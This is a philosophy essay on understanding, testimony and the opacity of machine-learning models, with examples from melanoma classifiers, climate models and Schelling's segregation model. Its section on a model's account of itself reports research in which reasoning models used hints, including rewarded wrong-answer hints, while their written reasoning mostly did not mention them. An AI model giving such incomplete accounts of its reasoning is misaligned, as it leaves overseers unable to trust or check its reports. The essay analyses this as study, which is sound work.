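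Carter and colleagues suggest that the experts had absorbed the traditional view that understanding is knowledge of causes. That may be so, but the other philosophers could just as easily have absorbed Pritchard's view. The researchers describe their analyses as exploratory and in need of replication, and two of them had already defended the theory that the results seemed to favour. Khalifa could also object that Kate, like Nero, was lucky in the evidence she received, since a sabotaged instrument would have pointed to hydrogen.

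### A true explanation from a bad method

Suppose an analyst, Nadia, wants to know why the program that sorts photographs of moles into harmless and cancerous classified one mole as cancerous. She runs a tool that marks the parts of the photograph that supposedly most affected the result, and it marks the mole's ragged border. She concludes that the border was the reason. She is right, and she can see what follows from this, such as that a smoother border would have lowered the score.

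But the tool only traces outlines. It would have marked the same border if someone had replaced the network's parameters with random numbers. Researchers check real tools for this fault by making the same replacement.

Kvanvig would say that Nadia understands the program's decision but doesn't know the reason for it. Grimm would say she has neither understanding nor knowledge, because the tool is a bad source that happened to be right. Pritchard would presumably call this Gettier luck, because the tool made its picture from the photograph alone. The picture comes between Nadia and the network, much as the dog came between the shepherd and the sheep. He would be more willing to say she understands if she had picked the only working tool from a menu of twelve, because that luck would be environmental.

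For Khalifa, Nadia is in Fiona's position. If the network had relied on the mole's colour, she would have seen the same picture and still blamed the border, so she has at best an inferior kind of understanding. Belkoniene similarly holds that a person can understand despite Gettier luck, but never to the highest degree. If a colleague tells Nadia about the fault, she loses her justification, but Dellsén would say that learning of the fault needn't by itself take away whatever understanding she has.

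None of this changes what Nadia can do with the photograph in front of her. Her explanation of it is true, so she will be right about what a smoother border would do. The next photograph is a different matter. Suppose that among photographs of moles with ragged borders, the border decides the output in 30% and the colour in the other 70%. Her tool marks the border every time, so the chance that the border was really the reason is

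$$\frac{1 \times 0.3}{1 \times 0.3 + 1 \times 0.7} = 0.3$$

This is the same chance as before she ran the tool. A better tool might mark the border in 90% of the photographs where it was the reason and in only 10% of the others. When that tool marked the border, the chance would be

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.3}{0.9 \times 0.3 + 0.1 \times 0.7} \approx 0.79$$

So even if Kvanvig is right that Nadia understands this decision, her colleagues shouldn't ask her about the next one. Wilkenfeld and colleagues mention this as a sensible reason to withhold both words from lucky people, since we often want to know who would also be right in closely related circumstances. Boyd makes being right in those circumstances a requirement for understanding, while Belkoniene treats it as something a person needs in addition to understanding. On either view, anyone who plans to use Nadia's explanations needs her to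 meet this requirement.

She can remove the luck for this photograph by testing her explanation. If she smooths the border and the score falls, then restores the border and finds that changing the colour makes no difference, she has ruled out the rival explanation herself. Her explanation is the same as before, but she is no longer right by luck. For the next photograph, she would have to run the test again or find a better tool.

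## Whether understanding can be taken from someone else's word

Nadia could have skipped the test and asked the people who built the mole program why it classified the photograph as cancerous. If they know that the ragged border was the reason and tell her, she will normally know it too. Philosophers disagree about whether she can also come to understand the classification by being told.

A passenger who knows that the next train arrives at 4:15 can pass this knowledge on to a stranger just by telling them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts this with a teacher explaining how type 2 diabetes works. Even if she explains it well, her students may not understand it. A student might correctly repeat that the body's cells stop responding properly to insulin, but have no idea why sugar then builds up in the blood.

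Philosophers call it testimony when one person tells another something. In *Understanding and Testimony*, Hazlett calls people "pessimists" if they think testimony can't transmit understanding in the way it transmits knowledge, and "optimists" if they think it can.

### The case for pessimism

The classicist Myles Burnyeat found the pessimistic view in Plato and thought it was right. In a passage quoted in Grimm's *Transmitting Understanding and Know-How* (2019), he points out that a schoolboy can learn from a good authority that certain propositions prove a theorem, and then knows this in the ordinary sense. But seeing how the propositions fit together into a proof is "something one can only do for oneself". Linda Zagzebski agrees, holding that a good teacher can at most recreate the conditions that produce understanding and hope that the student acquires it.

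Alison Hills reaches the same conclusion from her view that understanding consists of abilities. For example, someone who understands that a window shattered because a heavy brick hit it can work out that a raindrop would not have broken it. Abilities usually take practice, and hardly anyone learns to swim or ride a bike from a textbook. If understanding is an ability, hearing an explanation won't normally be enough to gain it.

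Hazlett replies to Zagzebski that belief is also first-hand. Nobody can believe something on another person's behalf, yet people still pass on knowledge. So pessimists need more than the point that each person has to see things for herself. They can still say that the schoolboy can believe his teacher simply by trusting her, but that trust alone won't make him see how the proof works.

Hazlett argues, against Hills, that the abilities are consequences of understanding, not parts of it. For example, people can predict what a climate policy would do because they understand climate change. If so, a speaker needn't transmit the abilities separately. He also doubts that abilities always take practice, citing a trick the chef Jacques Pépin teaches for testing meat. Lightly touching the thumb to the index finger makes the muscle below the thumb feel as firm as rare meat. Adding the middle finger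 makes it feel like medium rare, and so on up to the little finger for well done. Someone who hears this can test a steak correctly the first time.

### What the hearer already has

Pépin's trick works because the cook can already compare how firm two things feel. Grimm thinks this sort of preparation decides whether telling someone something gives them understanding. He was once waiting at Paddington Station when an announcement explained that the train to King's Cross was late because a passenger had fallen ill. He claims that everyone on the platform understood why the train was late. Similarly, a person who asks a friend why he is late and hears "traffic" understands immediately, because she already knows how traffic delays people.

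In *Testifying Understanding*, Boyd (2017) distinguishes what is easy for anyone to understand from what is easy for a particular person. In his baseball example, a pitcher deliberately throws four bad balls, letting the batter walk to first base, because this batter is excellent, the next one is poor, and the fielding side needs only one more out. A fan who didn't know how good the two batters were would understand the decision as soon as someone told her. A newcomer would still have to work out how the reasons fit together, and might fail.

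Grimm adds that receiving knowledge also takes preparation. A linguist can't pass on the knowledge that phonemes take variant allophones to someone who doesn't know either term. As he describes the pessimists' view, passing on knowledge is like handing someone a corkscrew, while passing on understanding is like handing over a box of corkscrew parts. He thinks the listener always has some assembling to do, and that the apparent difference between knowledge and understanding disappears when we compare equally well-prepared listeners.

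Grimm is right that a listener needs some preparation to gain either knowledge or understanding from what he is told, but understanding often needs more. The boy whose house burned down knows what all the words in "faulty wiring caused the fire" mean. That is enough for him to learn the cause from his father, but not enough for him to see how wiring could start a fire. So his father's sentence can give him knowledge but little or no understanding.

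Optimists can answer that the boy does understand the fire, though not very well. Xingming Hu, in *Is knowledge of causes sufficient for understanding?* (2020), argues that anyone who knows that Y caused X has at least a rudimentary understanding of why X happened. Morita (2024), in *Irreducibility of Understanding-Why to Knowledge of Cause*, describes Hu's example of a child who pushes a toy car and believes that it is moving because she pushed it. To know that the push was the cause, she must have some idea of what would have happened if she hadn't pushed the car, and she must be able to say that it would have moved even if she hadn't been humming. So knowing a cause involves being able to answer a few what-if questions.

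Morita objects that the child can answer the questions only because she already understands what it means to cause something, so she gains no new ability when she learns what moved the car. This seems too strong, because the concept of a cause doesn't tell her whether the push or something else moved this car. She couldn't have answered the questions before she learned what moved it.

But another of Morita's examples shows how little she might gain. Alice reads in a reliable textbook that ammonia molecules are polar (their electric charge is unevenly distributed) because they are shaped like a pyramid with a triangular base. She knows this, but when she reads that water molecules are bent, she can't work out that they are polar too. Hu accepts that knowing a cause is not enough for sophisticated understanding, so he could agree that Alice lacks it.

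### Explaining is more than telling

Hazlett thinks pessimists tend to oversimplify testimony by imagining one person asserting something and another believing it. People also explain things to each other, he argues, and explaining why something is so takes more than reciting the reasons. Alfred Hitchcock, for example, is said to have explained suspense by comparing two bombs under a table. If the bomb goes off, the audience is surprised, and if it doesn't, they feel suspense. An explanation can also be a conversation, in which the listener asks questions and the speaker finds out where the listener is stuck.

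Whether this counts as testimony is partly a matter of definition. If it does, people often get understanding from what others tell them. If it doesn't, the pessimists are right about testimony, but their conclusion no longer implies that people must work everything out alone. For example, the diabetes teacher can ask the student where the sugar goes when the cells don't take it up. The student still has to make the connection himself, but he might never have made it without her question.

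### Deferring about right and wrong

Moral questions are a useful test because many people find it odd to take someone's word on them, even when the speaker is reliable. *In defense of moral testimony* (Sliwa, 2012) discusses an example from Hills. Eleanor has always enjoyed meat but has recently realised that eating it raises moral issues. Instead of thinking about them further, she asks a friend, who tells her that eating meat is wrong. Eleanor believes it because the friend is normally reliable. Nobody would find it strange if she had instead taken her friend's word on whether animals can suffer.

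Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, considers several explanations for the difference. One is that there is no moral knowledge for the friend to pass on, but then Eleanor ought to stop making moral judgements altogether, whereas the usual complaint is that she should make up her own mind. Another is that people disagree so much about ethics that moral experts are too hard to identify, but that disagreement should make Eleanor doubt her own judgement just as much as her friend's.

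Hills's own explanation is that Eleanor gains moral knowledge but not moral understanding. She can't tell whether eating fish is also wrong, or whether meat would be acceptable if it didn't come from factory farms. Hills also thinks that people deserve moral credit for an action only if they do it for the reasons that make it right. A shopkeeper who gives customers the correct change only because someone told him to does the right thing, but his action has no moral worth.

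Julia Markovits disagrees with this last point. If a doctor tells a patient to take a medicine, the patient has a good reason to take it, even if he doesn't know how it works. Markovits thinks acting on moral testimony can be similar. Hills answers that Markovits's view makes it hard to say what the adviser has that the person following the advice lacks.

Sliwa denies that testimony is the problem. When relying on moral testimony does seem wrong, she blames ignorance, controversy or ulterior motives. In another of her examples, Sam sees a child drowning in a lake and phones a friend to ask whether he should save the child, since doing so would ruin his new suit. This is disturbing only because Sam shouldn't need to ask. She contrasts it with a couple whose parents are helping to pay for their wedding. They aren't sure whether it would be fair to ask the richer parents for more, and they know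 that they would benefit from deciding that it was. It is sensible for them to ask a friend with good judgement, just as it is sensible for a doctor treating a friend to ask a colleague to look at the X-ray.

Other cases count against a general ban. Hills discusses the philosopher Karen Jones's example of Peter, who is committed to opposing sexism but often fails to recognise it. Jones thinks he should accept what the women he knows tell him about it. In *Moral testimony and epistemic privilege*, Chamberlain (2024) describes believing a former prisoner who said that depriving him and his fellow prisoners of boiled eggs for so long was a real injustice. Chamberlain argues that even philosophers, who are supposed to be critical, should defer to marginalised people on some moral questions about their experiences.

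Lack of understanding probably explains only part of what is odd about Eleanor, since Peter lacks understanding too and his deference seems admirable. One difference is that Peter has tried to see the reasons and failed, while Eleanor hasn't. She could have asked her friend why eating meat is wrong, and it is strange that she didn't want to know. The couple have already thought about the reasons on both sides and want help weighing them.

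If this is right, Eleanor's mistake was to stop after one question. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony*, also by Boyd, distinguishes deferring to someone from cooperating with them, and argues that cooperative testimony can provide moral understanding. Her friend could describe how farmers keep the animals, and Eleanor could ask whether the same objection applies to fish. Some philosophers think even this would leave something out. Laura Callahan holds that moral understanding includes emotional responses, which are hard to pass on by testimony. *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, a later article by Sliwa, objects that Hills's list of abilities can't explain why first-hand experience matters.

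### Teams in which nobody understands the whole

The bank's engineer and auditor each know things about the loan network that the other doesn't. Suppose the bank stops counting tips as income, and the manager asks whether this will hurt applicants from the riverside district. The engineer knows that a drop in recorded income lowers an applicant's score much more if the applicant has large debts. The auditor knows that many people in the riverside district have large debts and live partly on tips. Neither can answer the manager alone, but the two facts together imply that the change will hurt these applicants.

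If they talk to each other, one of them will probably see this. She then understands it herself, just as Boyd's baseball fan did, because she already knew enough to use what she heard. But the two might never talk, and instead each enter what they know into a database, where a program combines the entries and sends the manager the right answer. The bank could then answer such questions, although nobody in it would see why the answers are right.

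Whether the bank understands the network depends on which account of understanding we accept. If understanding is the ability to answer a wide range of what-if questions, a group can have it even if no member does. People already talk about knowledge this way when they say that a space agency knows how to land a probe on Mars, though no single engineer could do it. If understanding means seeing the connections for oneself, as Burnyeat and Zagzebski think, nobody at the bank understands the network, because having a database doesn't mean that the staff see the connections themselves.

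The ability account seems more useful here, as long as it sets a high enough standard. A team that understands a network should be able to explain its answers if someone challenges them, and correct them if they are wrong. The engineer and auditor could do that by meeting. If the auditor leaves and nobody else can interpret her entries, the database may keep producing correct answers for a while, but the team has lost some of its understanding.

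A team can understand a model that no single member understands only if its members together have the necessary knowledge. Engineers could pool everything they know about a network's training and parameters and still not know why it classifies a particular 7 as a 1.

### What developers can tell a user

Suppose the developers tell Nadia that their program relies mainly on a mole's border and colour. How much this helps her depends on what she already knows. If she is a dermatologist, she knows that some dangerous moles have smooth borders, so she can work out that the program may miss them. A patient who hears the same sentence learns which features matter but may not be able to use that information. If the developers instead told Nadia that the program relies on unit 412 in the ninth layer, she would learn even less than the patient, because she doesn't know what makes that unit respond.

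She also has to decide whether to believe them. Hazlett divides a speaker's credibility into reliability, which is how likely they are to believe the truth about the matter, and sincerity, which is how likely they are to say what they believe. The developers may be sincere but unreliable if they have only tested the program on photographs of pale skin. Or they may know about a weakness and prefer not to mention it to a customer. Asking what tests they ran would give Nadia some evidence about both their reliability and their sincerity.

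Even a true general statement may not tell her whether the border or the colour decided the result for one particular photograph.

### A model's account of itself

A user can ask a large language model why it gave an answer. Many recent models also write out their reasoning before they answer, in a text called a chain of thought. Neither the explanation nor the chain of thought is necessarily an accurate account of how the model reached its answer, though both can read like first-hand reports.

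Hazlett's test is hard to apply here, because it is controversial whether a language model believes anything, and a speaker without beliefs can't be sincere. But Boyd mentions Jennifer Lackey's view of testimony, which avoids the problem. On her view, people learn from a speaker's words, not the speaker's state of mind, so the words need to be reliable. For a model's account of itself, this means that the account should have been different if something else had produced the answer.

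A language model's explanation of how it reached an answer may not match what it did. Developers train language models on text written by people, so a model can give the explanation a person would give even if it worked in another way. For example, it can add two numbers by a different route and then describe the school method of carrying digits. Such an explanation has the same fault as Nadia's tool, which would have marked the border whatever the program had relied on.

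In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning mentions the hints they use. They gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. There were six types of hint. In one, the prompt said that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. In others, the answer appeared in the question's metadata or in code for grading it, or the prompt said that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer when given the hint, the researchers took this as evidence that it had used the hint. They then checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint.

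Models sometimes change their answers by chance, so the researchers corrected for this. Some invented numbers show how. Suppose there are four options, and a model answers 100 questions without choosing the option that the hint will favour. With the hint added, it switches to the hinted option on 40 questions and to one of the two other options on 8. This suggests that about 4 switches to any one option happen by chance, so the hint caused about 36 of the 40. If the reasoning mentions the hint in 9 cases, the rate is

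$$\frac{9}{40 - 8/2} = 25\%$$

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where the model had used it, and DeepSeek R1's did in 39%, averaged over the types of hint. The reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than the reasoning that mentioned it, so the omissions weren't due to a lack of space. Both models also mentioned hints less often on harder questions.

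These rates make a mention of the hint much more informative than its absence. Suppose a model uses a hint half the time, mentions it in 25% of those cases, and never mentions a hint it hasn't used. If the reasoning mentions the hint, a reader can be sure that the model used it. If the reasoning doesn't, the chance that the model used it anyway is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.75}{0.5 \times 0.75 + 0.5 \times 1} \approx 0.43$$

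The reader started at 50%, so she has learned very little from a page of reasoning in which the hint doesn't appear. At DeepSeek R1's rate, the chance would be about 38%.

The researchers also trained models in six settings that rewarded them for choosing a wrong answer that a hint pointed to. The models learned to do this on more than 99% of the questions, but in five of the six settings their reasoning mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. In those five settings, anyone reading the reasoning to find out what the models had learned would nearly always have missed their use of the hint.

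The study has important limits. A model can use a hint like "the professor thinks it's A" without any intermediate steps, so it doesn't need to write about the hint. The questions were also all multiple choice. The researchers inferred that a model had used a hint from the change in its answers, which doesn't show how much the hint contributed compared with the rest of the question. Newer models have replaced both models tested, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to current ones without new measurements.

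METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, addressed the first of these limits in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It made the hints complicated enough that a model would have to work through them before using them, and the models' written reasoning nearly always showed this work. This fits the idea that written reasoning is most informative when the model needs it to reach the answer. A reader can therefore learn more from the steps of a long calculation than from a paragraph defending a choice the model could have made without writing anything.

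## Understanding a model and understanding the world with it

Suppose Nadia learns for certain that the mole program relied on a ragged border. She still doesn't know why moles with ragged borders are more often cancerous. A dermatologist may know why without knowing how the program works. Philosophers disagree about whether people can use a network they don't understand to understand disease or the climate.

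### Opacity and transparency

A system is opaque if its users don't or can't know the workings that matter. On the usual definition, from Humphreys's *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009), a process is epistemically opaque to a person X at a time *t* if X doesn't know all of its epistemically relevant elements at *t*. It is *essentially* opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know them all. Since one unknown element is enough to make a process opaque, it helps to add, as San Pedro does in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, that opacity comes in degrees.

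Whether a model is opaque to someone depends partly on which of its elements are relevant. If the relevant elements of the digit network are its parameters and multiplications, it isn't opaque to the woman with the printout, even though she can't explain its answers. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg on a similar problem. A computer that followed every molecule in a glass of water would produce a huge amount of tape, and Weinberg asks how anyone would recognise the water's temperature or turbulence in it. So the relevant elements must sometimes include larger patterns as well as single steps.

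Humphreys partly blames the speed of computers for opacity. Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, replies that even the simplest calculation on a modern computer is too fast to follow, but people can examine it afterwards. She distinguishes three kinds of transparency:

- functional transparency, which is knowing what algorithm, or step-by-step procedure, a program carries out;
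- structural transparency, which is knowing how the code carries out that algorithm;
- run transparency, which is knowing how the program actually ran on one occasion, including the hardware and the data.

Someone can have one kind of understanding without the others. Programmers may have written every line of a climate model and still not know what algorithm it follows as a whole, because over the years they have added patches that make it work but have no basis in climate theory.

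Creel also points out that a machine-learning system involves at least two algorithms, one that guides the learning and one that results from it. The digit network's engineer knows how training adjusts the parameters. She can read the code and record the details of any run. But she doesn't know the procedure the finished network uses to distinguish a 7 from a 1.

Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, have a practical reason to want to understand any neural network that sorts their data. Their software keeps about 100 of the 600 million collisions detected each second and discards the rest. If a faulty network did the sorting, they might never find out what they had lost.

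### From factorials to segregation

Sullivan, in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), argues that a network's opacity matters less than it seems. Her first example is a program that computes factorials, such as 7! = 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 5,040. The program can keep a running product (1, 2, 6, 24, 120, 720, 5,040), or it can rewrite 7! as 7 × 6!, then 6! as 6 × 5!, and so on down to 1 before it starts multiplying. A climate scientist whose model needs factorials doesn't have to know which method the computer uses, because both give the same answer. Sullivan calls hidden details like these an implementation black box.

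Her next example is the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Two types of coin lie on a checkerboard. A coin moves to the nearest empty square if more than 70% of its neighbours are of the other type, and this continues until no coin has to move. The board ends up segregated, even though a coin stays where it is when as few as 30% of its neighbours are of its own type.

Schelling's model provides a how-possibly explanation. It shows that segregation *could* arise from individual preferences, without racism in institutions. A how-actually explanation would identify what caused segregation in a real city, which requires evidence that people there move because of such preferences. Nobody had that evidence when Schelling introduced the model, and later studies provided only some. Sullivan calls a lack of evidence connecting a model to the phenomenon *link uncertainty*, and knowing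 how each coin moved in Schelling's model wouldn't have reduced it.

She accepts that some black boxes prevent understanding. If people knew only that mixed boards go in and segregated boards come out, Schelling's model would explain nothing. But she thinks researchers know more than this about neural networks. They know how they trained and tested a network, and they can roughly check what it relies on with saliency maps, which mark the parts of an input to which the output is most sensitive. The reliability of these maps is disputed.

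Her argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. Not knowing how a model carries out its steps needn't prevent people from understanding a phenomenon with it.
2. What researchers don't know about neural networks is mostly of this harmless kind.
3. Equally opaque networks provide different amounts of understanding, depending on their link uncertainty.
4. So it is mainly link uncertainty, not opacity, that limits understanding.

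### Three equally opaque networks

Sullivan supports the third step with three networks from the 2010s. Researchers at Mount Sinai in New York trained one of them, Deep Patient, on the medical records of over 700,000 people. They tested how well it predicted 78 conditions, including schizophrenia and severe diabetes, in 76,214 patients, and it improved predictive accuracy by 15%. Joel Dudley, who helped build it, admitted that the team didn't know how it worked.

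Sullivan thinks Deep Patient can explain how it is possible to predict many diseases from medical records alone, but not why anyone gets them. The network was surprisingly poor at predicting diabetes without complications. Its builders suspected this was because doctors screen for diabetes at routine check-ups, so the number of tests a patient has had reveals little. If so, the network's predictions depend partly on doctors' decisions to order tests, not just on the causes of disease.

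A second network classified photographs of moles, and its builders claimed that it outperformed dermatologists. Sullivan finds much less link uncertainty in this case, because doctors already have extensive evidence connecting a mole's appearance with melanoma, a skin cancer. She thinks the network can help doctors explain why a particular mole needs a biopsy. The researchers trained it mostly on photographs of white patients, so any understanding it provides is limited to that group.

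The third network, built by Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski, estimated people's sexual orientation from dating-site photographs. Given five photographs each of a gay and a straight person, it told them apart with 91% accuracy for men and 83% for women. The researchers took this as support for a theory that hormones before birth affect both orientation and the shape of the face. But many of the features the network used were cultural, such as grooming and how people pose for profile pictures, so the link between the network and the causes of sexual orientation is very weak.

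The three cases are good evidence that link uncertainty matters. They don't show that opacity is harmless, because the networks were all about equally opaque. To show that, Sullivan would need to compare models that are equally well linked to a phenomenon but differ in how opaque they are.

### Why a network isn't like a factorial

The philosophers Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart reject the second step. They argue that Schelling's model explains segregation only because we know the process in it, as Buijsman and Durán (2024) report in *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science*. Schelling wrote the rule about neighbours himself, whereas a network's builders don't write the rules it learns.

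Factorials differ from networks in the same way. A short rule gives n! for every n, so anyone who knows it knows what the program computes, whichever method the program uses. Nobody has such a rule for handwritten digits. If each image has 28 by 28 pixels and each pixel is either black or white, the number of possible images is

$$2^{28 \times 28} = 2^{784} \approx 10^{236}$$

The standard collection has 70,000 labelled images, 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. That is about 7 for every 10²³² possible images. Most of the unlabelled ones look like static, but far too many look like digits for anyone to label.

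The function a trained network computes is also hard to know. Its parameters determine an answer for every image, but they are too complicated to reason with, so researchers sometimes can't predict how a slight change to an image will affect the answer. The function isn't exactly the one people wanted, either. A network that classifies 99% of 10,000 test images correctly gets 100 wrong, and knowing that it was meant to classify digits doesn't help anyone work out which ones.

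Sullivan could reply that people don't need a rule, because they recognise a 7 when they see one. Recognising a 7 lets them mark the network's answers right or wrong, but it doesn't tell them what the network relied on, which they need to know to explain anything with the network.

Räz and Beisbart also argue that researchers don't fully understand why networks do well on new examples. In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues randomly shuffled the labels on training images. Networks memorised the shuffled labels but couldn't do well on new images. When trained on the correct labels, they could presumably have memorised those too, yet they learned something that worked on new images. Until researchers know what a network has learned, they can't rule out that its success rests on a feature unrelated to the causes they want to understand.

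### Finding the missing link

Sullivan's *Link Uncertainty, Implementation, and ML Opacity* describes a network for predicting which pneumonia patients would die. It classified patients with asthma as low risk. The correlation between asthma and lower risk was real, but it resulted from how hospitals were already treating those patients. A doctor who relied on the network to plan treatment might have withheld the care that kept them alive.

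Sullivan treats this as a failure of representation, since the data described the risk of death under existing treatment and the doctors needed to know the risk without it. Räz and Beisbart would say it is also a problem of opacity. Researchers can't find the fault until they know something about the network itself, that it predicts a lower risk for patients with asthma. Räz and Beisbart conclude that link uncertainty and ignorance of the model are not independent.

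This seems right. Researchers knew what evidence would connect Schelling's model to real cities, because they knew the model was about people's preferences for neighbours. Deep Patient's builders could run a clinical trial, but they would first have to find out which pattern in the network to test.

Räz and Beisbart therefore think that whether Sullivan is right depends on the kind of understanding. An opaque network can provide some objectual understanding of a subject, because this can consist partly in knowing correlations. Biologists likewise understand living things better by classifying them into species, although the classification doesn't explain anything. But understanding why something happens requires something close to a correct explanation, and for that researchers need to know how the network reproduces the phenomenon. Räz and Beisbart therefore think Sullivan is wrong about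 this stronger kind of understanding. They add that the question "how is it possible to predict many diseases with one model?" is about prediction rather than disease.

In *Mechanistic Models and the Explanatory Limits of Machine Learning*, Ratti and López-Rubio set a similar condition for biology. They adapt de Regt's idea of intelligibility and claim that a how-possibly model of a mechanism can become explanatory only if the modeller finds it intelligible.

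### A test case from climate science

The best case for Sullivan may be one where scientists already know a lot about the phenomenon. Buijsman and Durán discuss work by Benedikt Knüsel and Baumberger on why the Earth has warmed over the last hundred years. A simple model of the Earth's energy balance explains this with a single equation, which in one common form is

$$C\,\frac{dT}{dt} = F - \lambda T$$

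Here *T* is the warming, *F* is the extra heating from causes such as greenhouse gases, $\lambda$ is how much more heat the Earth loses to space for each degree of warming, and *C* is the heat needed to warm the Earth by one degree. Without the human contribution to *F*, the predicted warming disappears.

Knüsel and Baumberger examined a machine-learning model that gave the same result. It was about as accurate and agreed with known physics. They conclude that it too can explain why temperatures rose.

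Buijsman and Durán object that the machine-learning model indicates that human activity made the difference, but not why. The equation partly explains why, since it shows that warming continues until the Earth loses as much heat as it gains. They also doubt that the link to the climate would have been strong enough without the simpler model as a check. If they are right, the machine-learning model may add nothing to the explanation.

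The agreement with physics may also fail outside the training data. In 2018, climate scientists trained a network to stand in for a detailed simulation of clouds, and it did well on test cases. But it failed at sea-surface temperatures more than 4 °C above those in its training data, which is a serious flaw for modeling a warming climate.

### Sullivan's reply to Tamir and Shech

Michael Tamir and Elay Shech agree with Sullivan that some details of a model are irrelevant, just as it doesn't matter whether someone draws a map in red or blue ink. But they think another kind of detail does matter, such as which stations connect on a subway map.

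Sullivan replies that a detail's relevance depends on what someone wants to understand. The programming language is irrelevant to a scientist who uses a model to study pneumonia, but it may matter to an engineer who wants to know why the model keeps crashing in a hospital. People must always know the model's overall goal, but they need to know how it achieves that goal only if this bears on the link between the model and the phenomenon.

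Tamir and Shech suggest that machine-learning models help people understand relationships between features represented by the data, and that people shouldn't expect them to provide causal explanations as well. Sullivan thinks this is sometimes true but too narrow, because scientists usually study data to learn about something else. On her view, a model can lead scientists to an explanation even if it isn't one itself, but they must then support that explanation with other evidence.

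In her reply, she moves closer to her critics. She says that most machine-learning models provide only how-possibly explanations, and that the importance a model gives to different features matters for reducing link uncertainty. So researchers may need to know that the pneumonia network lowers its estimate for patients with asthma, even if they never need to know which parameters cause this.

### Jensen on phenomenological models

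Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, thinks Sullivan is wrong to compare networks with simplified models like Schelling's. Jensen compares them with phenomenological models, which describe a pattern in the data without giving the mechanism behind it. Kepler's ellipses, for example, were well linked to the planets' motions but didn't explain them, as Newton later did.

In Jensen's view, networks are also well grounded in evidence, but *mechanism uncertainty* prevents deeper understanding. This is uncertainty about the causal mechanisms behind the dependencies a network has found. Deep Patient's builders had plenty of data but needed a mechanism, while Schelling already had one and needed evidence that it operated in real cities.

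The comparison works well for the dating-site network. There is good evidence that something in those photographs correlates with how people describe their orientation, but we can't tell from the photographs alone whether this is due to hormones, grooming or something else. The comparison works less well for the pneumonia network, where the link itself was faulty because the data described a different risk from the one doctors wanted to know. Both kinds of uncertainty can affect the same network.

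Termine, Ratti and Facchini (*Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness*, 2024) also compare machine-learning models with phenomenological ones, partly because people can build machine-learning models with little regard to theories of the subject. McCormick (*Position*, 2026) gives a statistical reason for Jensen's caution. Where modern machine learning does best, many incompatible mechanisms generally fit the same observations, so a network's predictive success isn't enough to show that anyone has found the right mechanism.

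### Disputes about the word and disputes about the facts

If two sides agree about what a person can do but disagree about whether she understands, they disagree only about the word "understanding". Suppose a doctor uses Deep Patient. Sullivan and her critics would probably agree that the doctor can predict who is likely to develop schizophrenia and may find correlations worth testing, but can't yet say why a patient fell ill. Sullivan would say the doctor understands some possibilities, while Räz and Beisbart might credit the doctor with a little objectual understanding. They are describing the same abilities, so this part of the dispute is verbal.

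The difference between Jensen's new term and Sullivan's "link uncertainty" is also partly verbal. Sullivan wants evidence that the dependencies in a model match those in the world, so she could count a missing mechanism as a kind of link uncertainty. But they disagree in substance about what a network offers. On Sullivan's account, it can suggest a possible explanation for scientists to test, while on Jensen's it often provides only a pattern, and scientists have to come up with the explanation themselves.

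Another substantive question is whether researchers can reduce link uncertainty while leaving a network opaque, and an experiment could help answer it. Two teams could look for faults in the pneumonia network using the same hospital data, with only one team told how each feature affects the predictions. If the informed team found the problem with asthma more often, opacity would have been an obstacle for the uninformed team. The uninformed team could still compare predictions for patients with and without asthma if it thought of asthma, or it could check every feature in turn. But a fault might appear only when two features occur together, and 500 features form 124,750 pairs.

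The same question applies to the melanoma network, which Sullivan considers her strongest case. Where the network's link to the disease is well established, doctors already knew which features of a mole matter, so their understanding comes mainly from dermatology. Sullivan hopes the network will also detect new visual patterns. But doctors can't investigate a new pattern until someone has worked out what it is, which requires learning something about the network. They probably won't need to know the individual parameters, as Sullivan says, but they will need an accurate description of the pattern the network uses.

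## Simplified explanations of a model

Any description that doctors can use will be much simpler than the network it describes, so parts of it will probably be false. That is a problem if understanding, like knowledge, is factive, meaning that it requires truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Kvanvig as treating both as factive, and a milder version allows mistakes only on minor points. But scientists rely on idealizations, which are deliberately false assumptions such as frictionless planes, and they seem to understand the world better as a result.

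### Falsehoods that help people understand

Catherine Elgin, who denies that understanding has to be factive, compares an idealized model to a paint sample. The sample card has the colour of the paint and stands for it, but customers don't expect the wall to share the card's size or shape. Similarly, a physicist can use a model of a gas whose molecules never attract each other to see how pressure depends on volume, without believing that any such gas exists. However, the card really does have the colour the customer wants to know about, so the comparison illustrates how a true likeness can help despite other differences, but not how a falsehood can help.

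Strevens thinks a model of a gas may set the long-range forces between molecules to zero, and that this falsehood is informative. A physicist who knows that the forces aren't zero can infer from it that they make no difference to the pressure. She couldn't infer this if the model left them out.

Angela Potochnik goes further and defends falsehoods about things that do make a difference. She thinks scientists try to isolate causal patterns, which are regularities in how changes in one thing affect another, and that the world contains too many of these patterns to represent at once. One example is a model of vampire bats, which share blood with bats that failed to feed. According to the model, sharing can evolve because bats that return favours do better in the long run. The model treats reproduction as asexual and the population as infinite, which removes the effect of chance. Chance affects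 which traits spread in real populations, but including it would make the effect of returned favours harder to see.

Emily Sullivan and Kareem Khalifa replied to such views in 2019 that only the true part of an idealized model does the work. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, repeats their argument about the ideal gas law. Physicists can describe a gas more accurately with the virial equation,

$$\frac{PV}{nRT} = 1 + B\,\frac{n}{V} + C\left(\frac{n}{V}\right)^2 + \dots$$

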